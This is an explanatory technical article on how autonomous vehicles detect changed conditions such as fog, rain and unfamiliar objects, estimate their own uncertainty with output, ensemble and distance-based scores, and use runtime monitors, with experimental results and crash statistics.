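# How autonomous systems signal uncertainty and adapt when conditions change

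## Background: trained systems and changing conditions

Autonomous systems, such as driverless taxis, delivery drones and warehouse robots, sense their surroundings and act in them with little or no human supervision. Most now rely on machine learning. Engineers collect examples of the conditions they expect, fit a model to those examples, and test it on more of the same. This method assumes that conditions in use will resemble the examples. On public roads they often do not, for example when fog comes down, a lane closes or a mattress falls off a lorry. The model still produces an output for every camera frame, and that output can look as definite as it would under the expected conditions.

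Research on uncertainty and adaptation covers how a machine can detect that conditions have changed, estimate how reliable its outputs are, alert a planner or a person in time, and adjust its models or controls while it runs.

### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design of an autonomous car as a pipeline of separate modules. As the car approaches a pedestrian crossing, cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), wheel encoders and satellite positioning supply raw data. A localization stage compares these data with a map to work out where the car is. Perception finds and classifies nearby objects and estimates their positions and speeds. In this example, it detects a pedestrian thirty metres ahead, walking towards the kerb. Prediction forecasts where she will be over the next several seconds.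 Planning chooses a path and a speed, here a gentle stop before the crossing, and control turns that plan into steering, throttle and braking.

The sensors have different weaknesses, which is one reason to carry several. Lidar supplies three-dimensional shape and cameras read signs and traffic-light colours, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), while radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog or dust that blocks a camera's view. Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the company argues that cameras with enough driving data can match systems with more types of sensor at a fraction of the hardware cost.

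Each module in a modular driving system passes a compact summary to the next and discards the rest. If the perception module labels a pedestrian as a signpost, the prediction module forecasts that she will stay still, and the planner gets no signal to slow down. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call these interfaces brittle in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Engineers may tune a perception module for detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and the planner may receive late or coarse information.

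An end-to-end model replaces the chain with a single trained system that maps sensor data to a planned path, or directly to steering and acceleration. Training adjusts every part of the network to reduce errors in the final driving output, so the model can learn whatever internal summary works best for driving. Tesla switched to this approach in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, and the British company Wayve also trains one model for the whole task. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, conceding that modular code was "so much easier to debug". Modularity also matters for uncertainty because engineers can attach confidence scores to named intermediate results, such as a box around a pedestrian, which a pure end-to-end network may not have.

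End-to-end training does not remove the problem of unfamiliar conditions either. A model that learns by copying human drivers is trained mostly on situations that competent drivers get into. Guan and colleagues explain that once the model strays a little from what a human would have done, it reaches states that are rare in its training data, makes larger errors there, and strays further.

In current practice the two designs overlap a good deal. Many systems called end-to-end still compute objects, maps or occupied space as intermediate steps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that is trained as a whole but also outputs explicit objects and road elements. One component fuses sensor data for quick reactions. A slower vision-language model, which relates images to general knowledge, handles odd scenes such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane,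 where turning around is sensible even though the lane is clear. A separate layer then checks every path the system proposes. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, defended this caution by saying that even the largest models "still hallucinate", though Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument. Nebot and Berrio Perez are more favourable to end-to-end learning and read the early operating evidence as a sign that it copes with rare scenes.

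### Kinds of change

Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the data it receives in use. A single input unlike the training data is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. If x is the sensor input and y is the correct answer, such as "pedestrian" or "free road", the training data have a joint distribution p(x, y). This equals p(x) times p(y given x), or p(y) times p(x given y). *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts by which of these factors changes, and treats object classes absent from training as a separate case.

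| What changes | Condition | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, with unchanged meaning (covariate shift) | p(x) changes; p(y given x) does not | Training in clear weather, use in fog: a pedestrian is still a pedestrian |
| Object classes (semantic shift) | y takes a value absent from the training labels | A horse-drawn cart, for a detector with no such category |
| Frequencies (label shift) | p(y) changes; p(x given y) does not | Training on roads with few cyclists, use in a city full of them |
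| Meaning (concept shift) | p(y given x) changes; p(x) does not | The same road-surface features mean "safe" when dry and "unsafe" when wet |

The vocabulary is not settled. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses "label shift" for the arrival of a new class, while Maharana and colleagues use it for a change in how frequent the existing classes are.

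The clean cases are also idealisations. Fog thick enough to hide a person changes what the image means as well as how it looks, because a grey patch that would have meant empty road on a clear day may now contain somebody. The wet-road example fits its definition only if the features the model uses don't capture the water. Black ice comes closer, since it can look like ordinary tarmac. A monitor (a component that watches the system and raises an alarm) can detect fog from the images, but it cannot detect a pure concept shift that way, because the images are the same as before. It needs another signal, such as wheel slip. A check on single images can also miss a change in frequencies, because each bicycle looks familiar even if bicycles are more common than they were in training.

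Trained systems can receive unfamiliar inputs for reasons other than weather. Hodge and colleagues list hardware faults, such as a camera that starts to produce blurred images or a mounting that degrades and vibrates, and software faults, such as a temperature module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. Gaps in data collection are another cause, since the most dangerous situations are the hardest to record. Relocation can also be a cause, as when somebody imports a car built for American roads into Britain.

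The timing of a change matters as much as its kind. When a car drives into a tunnel, the images change suddenly and obviously, but the system has little time to respond. Rain that thickens over half an hour, or dirt that builds up on a lens, changes the images gradually, so there is no obvious point at which to raise an alarm. Night and winter recur, so a system that has adjusted to them once benefits from keeping what it learned. Standard benchmarks for test-time adaptation, in which a model updates itself on unlabelled inputs during use, mostly switch abruptly between conditions of equal length. Maharana and colleagues consider this too regular to represent real deployment. They also note that consecutive driving frames show mostly the same kinds of object. A hundred frames from behind one lorry are therefore a poor sample of the road, and a monitor can easily mistake a change of scene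 for a change of conditions.

### The operational design domain

No manufacturer of today's driverless cars promises that they can drive everywhere in all weather. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering body SAE International, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) define the term in nearly the same words. The ODD covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, along with traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

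The boundary of an ODD can be unclear. SAE describes a motorway system that requires visible lane lines and comes to a stretch where they have worn away. It can continue for a short distance using its map, its other sensors and the vehicle ahead. If the lines stay missing for longer, it prompts a person to take over. The system therefore has to determine when a temporary disturbance has become an exit from the ODD.

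An operational design domain (ODD) describes operating conditions, while a training set is a finite collection of recordings, so the two never match exactly. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD, so there is no claim that the car can read it. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the model may never learn it if it appears in only a handful of training images. Training can also create a gap when developers choose the settings that give the best overall score and the resulting model happens to miss one particular sign.

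These failures call for different checks. A car in Lyon on a dry afternoon meets every ODD condition on location, weather and time, so an ODD check raises no alarm when the rare sign appears. Comparing the image with the training data might raise one. Neither check would reliably catch a sign that was in the training data but that the model still failed to learn. The monitor has to look for evidence of error in the model itself to catch that failure.

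### Two kinds of uncertainty

Data uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. For example, a blurred shape in fog might be a pedestrian or a post, and another million foggy images from the same camera would leave it just as ambiguous. Model uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data, so more data would reduce it. A model is unsure, or ought to be, about a clear image of an overturned lorry if its training data included few lorries from that side. The research literature calls data uncertainty aleatoric and model uncertainty epistemic, which *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) defines as "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge".

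Authors often describe data uncertainty as irreducible, but this is true only for a fixed set of measurements. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both data and model uncertainty, defines data uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true distribution, and notes that measuring something else as well can reduce it. For example, if radar shows that a shape in the fog is moving, the shape is almost certainly not a post.

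The distinction is useful because it suggests different remedies. Slowing down or consulting another sensor helps with an ambiguous image, while a gap in the model's learning calls for a cautious fallback now and new training examples later. But the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to measure separately. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports findings in which scores meant to measure data uncertainty detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as scores meant for model uncertainty. Model-uncertainty scores also predicted disagreement among human labellers, which reflects ambiguous data, as well as data-uncertainty scores did. The paper concludes that no exact split is possible, so a high "model uncertainty" reading on a vehicle is best treated as a clue about the cause.

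### Who has to respond

The purpose of a warning depends on who is driving. SAE's six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), rank systems by how they divide roles between person and machine. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. At both levels a human driver supervises throughout, watching the road and correcting mistakes without waiting for an alert. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its ODD, and the person may stop watching but must respond to a takeover request. At Levels 4 and 5 the people on board are passengers, so the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which the EU regulation defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Level 4 systems drive within an ODD, while a Level 5 system would drive wherever a human could.

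A driverless vehicle may get remote help while still doing the driving itself. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed.

The levels describe the roles of the driver and the system, not how well the system drives. Nebot and Berrio Perez use the label "L2++" for supervised systems that can steer, brake and handle junctions all the way to a destination while the driver remains responsible. If such a system fails to detect its own uncertainty, an attentive driver may catch the error. A driverless car lacks that safeguard. Waymo calls the route from driver assistance to full autonomy "a false summit", partly because human supervisors may compensate for the system in novel situations that a driverless car would have to handle alone.

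### From noticing to checking

An error in one component may or may not be serious for the vehicle as a whole. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that engineers should judge unfamiliar inputs by how they affect the competence of the whole robot. For example, a car that mistakes a roadside statue for a pedestrian loses little by slowing down, but it may hit a pedestrian if it makes the opposite mistake.

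On that view, a system copes with change by detecting it, quantifying the resulting uncertainty, communicating or acting on that uncertainty, and adapting, after which the result is checked. Suppose a car drives into fog. It must detect that its images no longer resemble its training images and estimate how much less certain its perception has become, perhaps as a wider margin around each pedestrian's estimated position. The planner can use that margin to slow the car, or the system can alert a driver or a remote assistant in time to respond. If the fog persists, the car may adapt by giving radar more weight or adjusting its perception model. Engineers then have to check that the response was right and that the adjusted system still works when the fog lifts.

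According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, and these rules require manufacturers to monitor and report performance after deployment. One of the resulting texts, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is still in its objection period. Under a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

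## How weather and unfamiliar scenes cause errors

A car that drives into fog loses information at its sensors, before any software runs. Fog droplets scatter light out of the path between an object and the camera. They also scatter daylight into that path, so distant objects fade towards the grey of the fog. Koschmieder's law, the standard model of this effect, gives the brightness I of a pixel as

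I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

Here J is the object's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and d is the distance in metres. The extinction coefficient β measures how quickly the fog removes light with distance. The factor t is also the share of the object's contrast that remains.

*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a set of simulated driving scenes with fog of known density, defines visibility V as the distance at which contrast drops to 5% of its clear-air value. The fraction of contrast left at distance d is exp(−βd), where β is the fog's extinction coefficient, so setting exp(−βV) to 0.05 gives V = ln(20)/β, or about 3/β. At a visibility of 100 m, β is about 0.03 per metre, and a car 50 m ahead keeps exp(−1.5), or about 22%, of its contrast.

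A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the share of its power that survives the round trip to an object at range R is exp(−2αR), where α is the extinction coefficient for the lidar's light. With the same value of 0.03 per metre, an echo from 50 m keeps exp(−3), or about 5%. This doesn't mean lidar is worse than a camera in fog, because echo strength can't be compared directly with contrast, and a lidar only needs an echo above its detection threshold. The echo from a reflective number plate may still exceed that threshold when the echo from a dark coat does not. Droplets near the sensor also send back echoes, and if one is stronger than the echo from the object behind it, the lidar reports a point in mid-air and misses the object. At 50 m visibility, the simulated lidar returned almost nothing from beyond about 36 m.

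Fog has little effect on automotive radar. Radar's wavelength is about 4 mm, while fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, so the waves pass through with negligible loss. But radar gives a much coarser picture. When Panwar and colleagues added it to a detector using cameras and lidar, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, and the gain was smallest in the densest fog. Their test may understate radar's value, since the simulated unit faced forwards and covered only 43% of the labelled vehicles within range.

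Drops on a lens or windscreen distort parts of the image, and a wet road reflects the sky and other cars' lights. Falling rain and snow thin out distant lidar points and add false ones close to the car. Low sun can saturate a camera's pixels, and strong sunlight adds false points to lidar data. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) reproduced this lidar effect in software as one of 72 sensor disturbances in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. Darkness mainly affects cameras, because lidar and radar emit their own signals.

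### Lost information and unfamiliar images

Fog removes information from an image and makes what remains unlike the training data. Panwar and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate these two effects. They trained a standard object detector, YOLOv8-m, on clear simulated images and tested it on the same scenes at three fog densities, with 7,188 frames at each. They then trained a separate detector on each density. In the table, precision is the share of reported vehicles that are real, and recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector reports. Mean average precision (mAP) combines the two over a range of confidence thresholds.

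| Visibility | Precision, clear-trained | Recall, clear-trained | mAP, clear-trained | mAP, fog-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.808 | 0.623 | 0.692 | – |
| 165 m | 0.818 | 0.558 | 0.561 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.775 | 0.440 | 0.459 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.689 | 0.253 | 0.272 | 0.647 |

In the densest fog, the clear-trained detector lost 0.42 of its mAP, and training on fog recovered about nine-tenths of that loss. Most of the loss therefore came from unfamiliarity, since the evidence was still in the image but the clear-trained detector had not learned to use it. That share is approximate. At 100 m visibility, the fog-trained detector beat the clear-weather score, probably because fog also obscures distracting backgrounds. Both training and test fog came from the same simulator, and the scenes contained no labelled pedestrians or cyclists, so real fog would probably leave a larger gap.

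Removing the fog from images before detection helped less. The best of three methods recovered between a third and a half of the lost accuracy. One neural network's restored images were far closer to the clear originals than those from a simple 2009 method, but the detector did no better on them overall. An image that looks repaired to an engineer may still lack the edges and outlines that the detector relies on.

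An unfamiliar scene, such as an overturned lorry, can cause the same errors in perfect weather, and a better sensor would not help.

### How a missed object reaches the plan

The table also helps explain why a failing system's output can look normal. Between clear air and the densest fog, recall fell by more than half while precision fell by about 15%. The detector missed many more vehicles, but most of those it still reported were real. The 2025 survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* lists what a detector typically passes to the prediction module, and the list includes only properties of detected objects: how likely each is to be present, its class and its bounding box. An undetected car has no entry, and therefore no low confidence score to warn the planner, so the detector's output can be identical to its output for an empty lane.

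*ObsDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark of real bad-weather recordings, tests whether models can estimate how much each sensor can observe.

Tracking software bridges short gaps in detection by remembering objects from earlier frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a case in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The tracker drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If every frame were an independent chance to detect the vehicle, a rough estimate from the fog experiment's recall figures would put the probability of nine misses in a row at about 0.015% (0.377⁹) in clear air and 7% (0.747⁹) in the densest fog. But frames are not independent. A car too faint to detect in one frame is usually too faint in the next, which makes long runs of misses more likely than this estimate. A nearby car is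 also easier to detect than the average one, which makes them less likely.

Intermittent detections can also disrupt planning. *ADPerf* (2025) describes a failure in which an overloaded system dropped sensor frames and its tracker declared some obstacles gone after more than a second without a detection. When an obstacle was detected again, the tracker treated it as new, so the prediction module had no past positions to work from and forecast its path badly. The car replanned repeatedly and then froze. Fog or spray could cause similar gaps in detection. On a real car, Lambertenghi and colleagues saw detections of parked vehicles vanish and reappear between frames, although the system still detected at least 94% of vehicles within five metres on average.

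The cost of a perception error depends on speed and distance. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the braking that a falsely detected object would cause as

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv × t))

where Δv is the speed at which the car is closing on the object, R is the distance to it and t is the system's reaction delay. Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a delay of half a second. A false, stationary object 25 m ahead calls for 6.4 m/s² of braking, which is hard enough to risk a collision from behind.

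The same arithmetic applies to a real object that the car detects late. If fog hides a stopped vehicle until it is 36 m away, a car travelling at 15 m/s must brake at 3.9 m/s², which is firm but manageable. At 25 m/s (90 km/h) it must brake at 13.3 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver even on a dry road. No planner can then prevent the crash by braking alone, so the car has to slow down earlier, while its list of objects still looks normal.

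### Tests of complete driving systems

Lambertenghi and colleagues drove a modified Volkswagen Passat along 450 m of a public street with parked cars, three curves and no lane markings. A small neural network steered from camera images alone while the car held 20 km/h. The car completed all three runs in normal conditions. With a wet road, mud on the windscreen, sun glare or raindrops, it completed one of twelve runs. All three glare runs ended in collisions, two of them within the first 14% of the route. After further training on artificially corrupted images, the same network completed all twelve runs. The failures show how quickly a model can fail on a road it knows when the light or the surface changes, but they are weak evidence about current robotaxis, because the network's design dates from 2016 and it had learned to drive on that street.

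The team also injected artificial disturbances into the live sensor data and compared the results with tests on recordings. For the camera network, steering error on recorded images had a moderate rank correlation of 0.56 with failures on the road, but none of the five worst cases on the recordings were among the five worst on the road. The correlation was weaker, at 0.40, for a separate lidar-based system. Under one type of random noise, that system kept about 96% of its detections on recordings, yet the car failed at all three severities. Tests on recordings don't capture how a small steering error changes the next image, or how a brief gap in detection changes the plan.

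Larger research planners also do worse in simulated bad weather. *GraphWorld* (2026) reports tests on nuScenes-C, which adds artificial corruptions to recorded city drives. The existing planner SparseDrive had average collision rates of 0.30% in snow, 0.31% in rain and 0.36% in fog. GraphWorld's planner had lower rates of 0.16% to 0.17%, still about twice its 0.08% on clean data. In these open-loop tests, the planned path had no effect on the recorded traffic, so the rates don't measure crash risk.

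### How closely artificial weather matches real weather

Much of this evidence depends on artificial weather, because researchers cannot control the density of fog on a real road. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested whether artificial corruptions are a good enough substitute for real ones. They tested many models that had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images, to label every pixel as road, person, car and so on. Each model was scored on Cityscapes images with each of 15 artificial corruptions, at the middle of five severity levels, and on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night.

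Across the models, average scores on the artificial corruptions correlated at 0.76 with scores on the real photographs. The correlation was highest for snow, at 0.87. It was only 0.35 between artificial and real fog, and only 0.27 between artificial brightness changes and real night. Scores in artificial fog therefore account for about 12% of the variation between models in real fog. Oddly, an artificial frost effect, which lays a semi-transparent picture of frost over the image, predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.68.

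One likely reason is that common benchmarks generate fog with a general image filter. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) contrasts such filters with physical simulations, in which the effect depends on depth, the shape of the scene and the lighting. *FogDrive* uses physically simulated fog, which is more credible than filtered fog, but still advises checking any result against real measurements.

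Even a high correlation shows only that models which do well in artificial snow tend to do well in real snow. This helps in choosing between models, but does not show how many errors the chosen model will make. In the Passat tests, for example, the camera network completed its route with artificial raindrops at the highest severity but failed all three runs with real ones, though on a longer route.

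### Crash records and what averages hide

Crash records avoid the problem of artificial weather, but isolating the effect of one condition is hard. In an early attempt, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) matched each of 548 crashes involving Level 4 vehicles in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same or similar places and times. Its odds ratios compare how common a condition was in the Level 4 crashes with how common it was in the human-driven ones. The ratio was 5.25 (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79) for dawn or dusk, 1.99 (1.42 to 2.78) for turning and 0.34 (0.20 to 0.58) for rain.

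Every case in the study is a crash, so its ratios, including the fivefold one for dusk, describe the mix of crashes and not the risk per mile. Rain might be scarce among the automated crashes because radar works well in it, or because operators kept their test cars off the road in heavy rain. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that changing light and long shadows interfere with the sensors at dusk, but they did not test that explanation. Both comparisons reverse in their full, unmatched data, which also include Level 2 driver-assistance systems. There, dawn or dusk accounts for 3.5% of automated crashes and 4.9% of human ones, and rain accounts for 11% of automated crashes and 5% of human ones. The dusk figure is still a good reason to test systems in low light, though it is a poor estimate of the danger.

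Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less frequent, with about three where the human rate would predict 58. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

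This is strong evidence about ordinary driving in those cities but much weaker evidence about rare conditions. Waymo acknowledges that its cities get no appreciable snow, that its human benchmark is not adjusted for time of day and that it has not yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes alone. The comparison covers surface streets but not motorways. Quartz (2026) adds that analysts have pointed out that the cars are restricted to urban roads the company has already mapped.

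An overall crash rate is an average of the rates in each condition, weighted by the share of miles driven in that condition. Suppose dense fog made up 0.1% of Waymo's miles and its cars had injury crashes twenty times as often there as elsewhere. The extra risk in fog would raise the overall injury crash rate by only 1.9%, from 0.67 to 0.68 per million miles.

Analyzing the foggy miles separately would be of limited help. On the same assumption, the cars would have driven about 271,000 miles in fog. If those miles included no injury crashes, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of miles) would give a 95% upper limit of about 11 injury crashes per million miles. That is nearly three times the human average across all weather, so even a perfect record in fog could not rule out a serious weakness. The cars have driven too few miles in snow to set a useful limit. Flooded roads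 are also a small part of city driving, but they led Waymo to issue a recall.

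## Scoring how uncertain or unfamiliar an input is

Crash records are little help in predicting how a car will perform in snow if it has rarely driven in it, so the system needs a warning based on the input itself. A monitor takes an input, such as a camera frame, and computes a single number, called a score, that should rise as the input becomes less familiar or the model's output less reliable. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

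The score can draw on several stages of the model. A typical image classifier turns a frame x into a list of numbers called features, f, which describe its content. A final layer turns the features into one raw number per class, the logit z_k. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

### Scores from the model's output

The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the model's top class:

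s = 1 − max_k p_k

If a classifier gives 0.55 to "pedestrian" and 0.45 to "post", s is 0.45. Predictive entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. With two classes it peaks at one bit, when each has 0.5.

Both scores inherit a weakness from softmax. The probabilities must add up to one over the classes the model knows, so a horse-drawn cart has to come out as some mixture of "car", "lorry" and the rest, and nothing prevents that mixture from being 99% "lorry". Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12 and 2 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 2 and −8, although the network responded much more strongly in the first case. The energy score keeps that information:

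E = −ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here E is about −12 for the first pair and −2 for the second, so the second input counts as less familiar. The score helps only if unfamiliar inputs produce smaller logits, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

Output scores are also a poor guide to missed objects, which may have no detection to score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested this with a lidar detector on 6,019 frames of city driving. In 15% of the frames, the detector missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead of the car. A monitor that treated low confidence as a warning sign did worse than chance at picking out those frames, probably because they contained more objects overall, so at least one detection was more likely to have a very high score.

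### Disagreement between models

High entropy may reflect either data uncertainty or model uncertainty. An ensemble, meaning several models trained separately for the same task, helps to tell these apart. If M models give the probabilities p_1 to p_M, and p̄ is their average, then

disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

The first term is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The second is the average uncertainty of the individual models' predictions, which estimates data uncertainty. Subtracting the second from the first gives an estimate of model uncertainty.

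Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.9 that a shape is a pedestrian and another gives 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of one bit. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, and the disagreement is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both models give 0.5 instead, the average and its entropy stay the same, but each prediction has an entropy of one bit, so the disagreement is zero. A planner that receives only the average cannot distinguish the first case, which points to model uncertainty, from the second, which points to data uncertainty.

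Low disagreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is reliable than high disagreement is that it is unreliable, because models trained on the same images can make the same mistakes on inputs those images don't cover. Suppose an image shows a person in an unusual costume, and two models each give a probability of 0.02 that it contains a person. Their disagreement is zero and the total entropy is only 0.14 bits, so both scores are low even though the models are wrong. An ensemble of five models also needs about five times the computation of one model.

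Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty by running a single trained model repeatedly, switching off a random part of the network each time, and measuring how much the outputs vary. In *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025) applied it to forecasts of a simulated ferry's motion and an office robot's path. They also used a score based on reconstruction error to judge whether each forecast was unfamiliar. For the robot, this score flagged 51% of the forecasts, but the dropout variance flagged none as uncertain. Isaku and colleagues read that as a possible sign of overconfidence.

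### Distance from the training data

Other scores ignore the model's stated confidence and measure how far an input lies from the training examples. To compute the Mahalanobis distance, engineers store the mean features μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the features spread and how they vary together. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean, adjusted for that spread:

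D(f) = min_c √((f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c))

With a single feature, this is the number of standard deviations to the nearest mean. The formula assumes that each class forms one roughly elliptical cluster. If pedestrians by day and pedestrians at night form two clusters, their mean falls in the empty space between them, and a strange input that lands there will score as familiar. The method is also fairly slow. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) note in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of features, and ResNet-50, a common image network, produces 2,048 features.

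Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It measures the distance from the new features to the k-th closest stored training example, f₍k₎:

r(f) = ‖f − f₍k₎‖

The method has to search the stored examples for every frame, which Pasarkar and Dieng describe as a significant overhead. The choice of k also affects the score. If k is 50 and the training set contains ten pictures of a particular road sign, the fiftieth neighbour must be a picture of something else, so the sign may score as unfamiliar even if the model recognises it correctly.

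Reconstruction error needs a separate network, usually an autoencoder, which compresses an image x and then rebuilds it as x̂. The score is the difference between the two:

e(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

An autoencoder trained on ordinary streets should rebuild an unfamiliar scene badly, but its error also depends on how much fine detail the image contains. Dense fog leaves a smooth grey picture that can be easier to rebuild than a familiar street full of leaves and railings.

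### How well the scores work on driving images

Researchers usually compare scores by their AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of unfamiliar inputs correctly flagged against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, over all possible thresholds. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

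*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tested several scores on a network trained to label every pixel of Cityscapes images. Each score had to separate ordinary Cityscapes images from images with real obstacles on the road, digitally inserted objects, artificial fog or artificial rain.

| Score (AUROC) | Real obstacles | Inserted objects | Artificial fog | Artificial rain |
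|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Gradient size (GradNorm) | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Density of foundation-model features | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The energy score did no better than guessing. The nearest-neighbour result for rain is below 0.5, so rainy images tended to lie closer to the training images than clean ones did. These scoring methods come from research on classifiers that give one label to a whole image, and they may not suit networks that label each pixel. Still, the results show that a score that does well on a standard image benchmark can fail on street images.

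The method in the last row uses features from Grounding DINO, a foundation model (a large network pre-trained on very varied data). A second network learns how common each combination of features is among the training images, and the score is high when the combination is rare. Much of the method's success seems to come from the varied pre-training data. The same type of network trained only on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, did almost as well on artificial rain (0.99) but worse on real obstacles (0.86).

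The near-perfect figures make the method look better than it is, though. Keser and colleagues also set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones got through. No images with thick artificial fog got through, but 36% of those with light fog and about 35% of those with real rain did. The artificial rain included drops on the lens, which are easy to detect, while the real photographs showed only wet surroundings. The method also scores the image as a whole, so locating an obstacle takes a different kind of detector.

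A benchmark presented at a software-testing conference in April 2026 tested nine detectors on simulated and real driving images, adding three artificial weather effects and four kinds of adversarial attack (small changes designed to fool a model). Detectors based on distance did best most consistently, followed closely by density-based ones. Those based on reconstruction, or on generative adversarial networks (which learn to produce realistic images), were more erratic. This ranking seems to conflict with the poor nearest-neighbour results in the table, unless the features matter more than the formula. Distance can reveal a change only if that change affects the network's features, and a network trained to tell road from pavement may have learned to ignore rain.

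Camera faults affect the monitor as well as the model it checks. *On the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Camera-based Systems* (2024), a study from Johannes Kepler University Linz, tested detectors under sensor degradation, dirt on the lens, bad weather and motion blur, and found weaknesses in all of them. Changing a single pixel, as an ageing sensor might, could noticeably alter a detector's performance. A monitor that uses the same camera as the perception model is therefore a poor check on that camera.

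### Three kinds of monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by the question each one answers:

- An ODD monitor checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain, usually by applying explicit rules to position, speed or weather.
- An OOD monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data.
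- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs that the model is handling this particular input wrongly.

These correspond to the three kinds of gap that Hodge and colleagues illustrated with traffic signs, but the labels differ from common usage. Dario and colleagues count any score computed from the model's own features or outputs as an OMS monitor, because an anomaly there could come from the input or from how the model processes it. By that definition, energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores are usually OMS monitors, although most papers call them OOD detectors.

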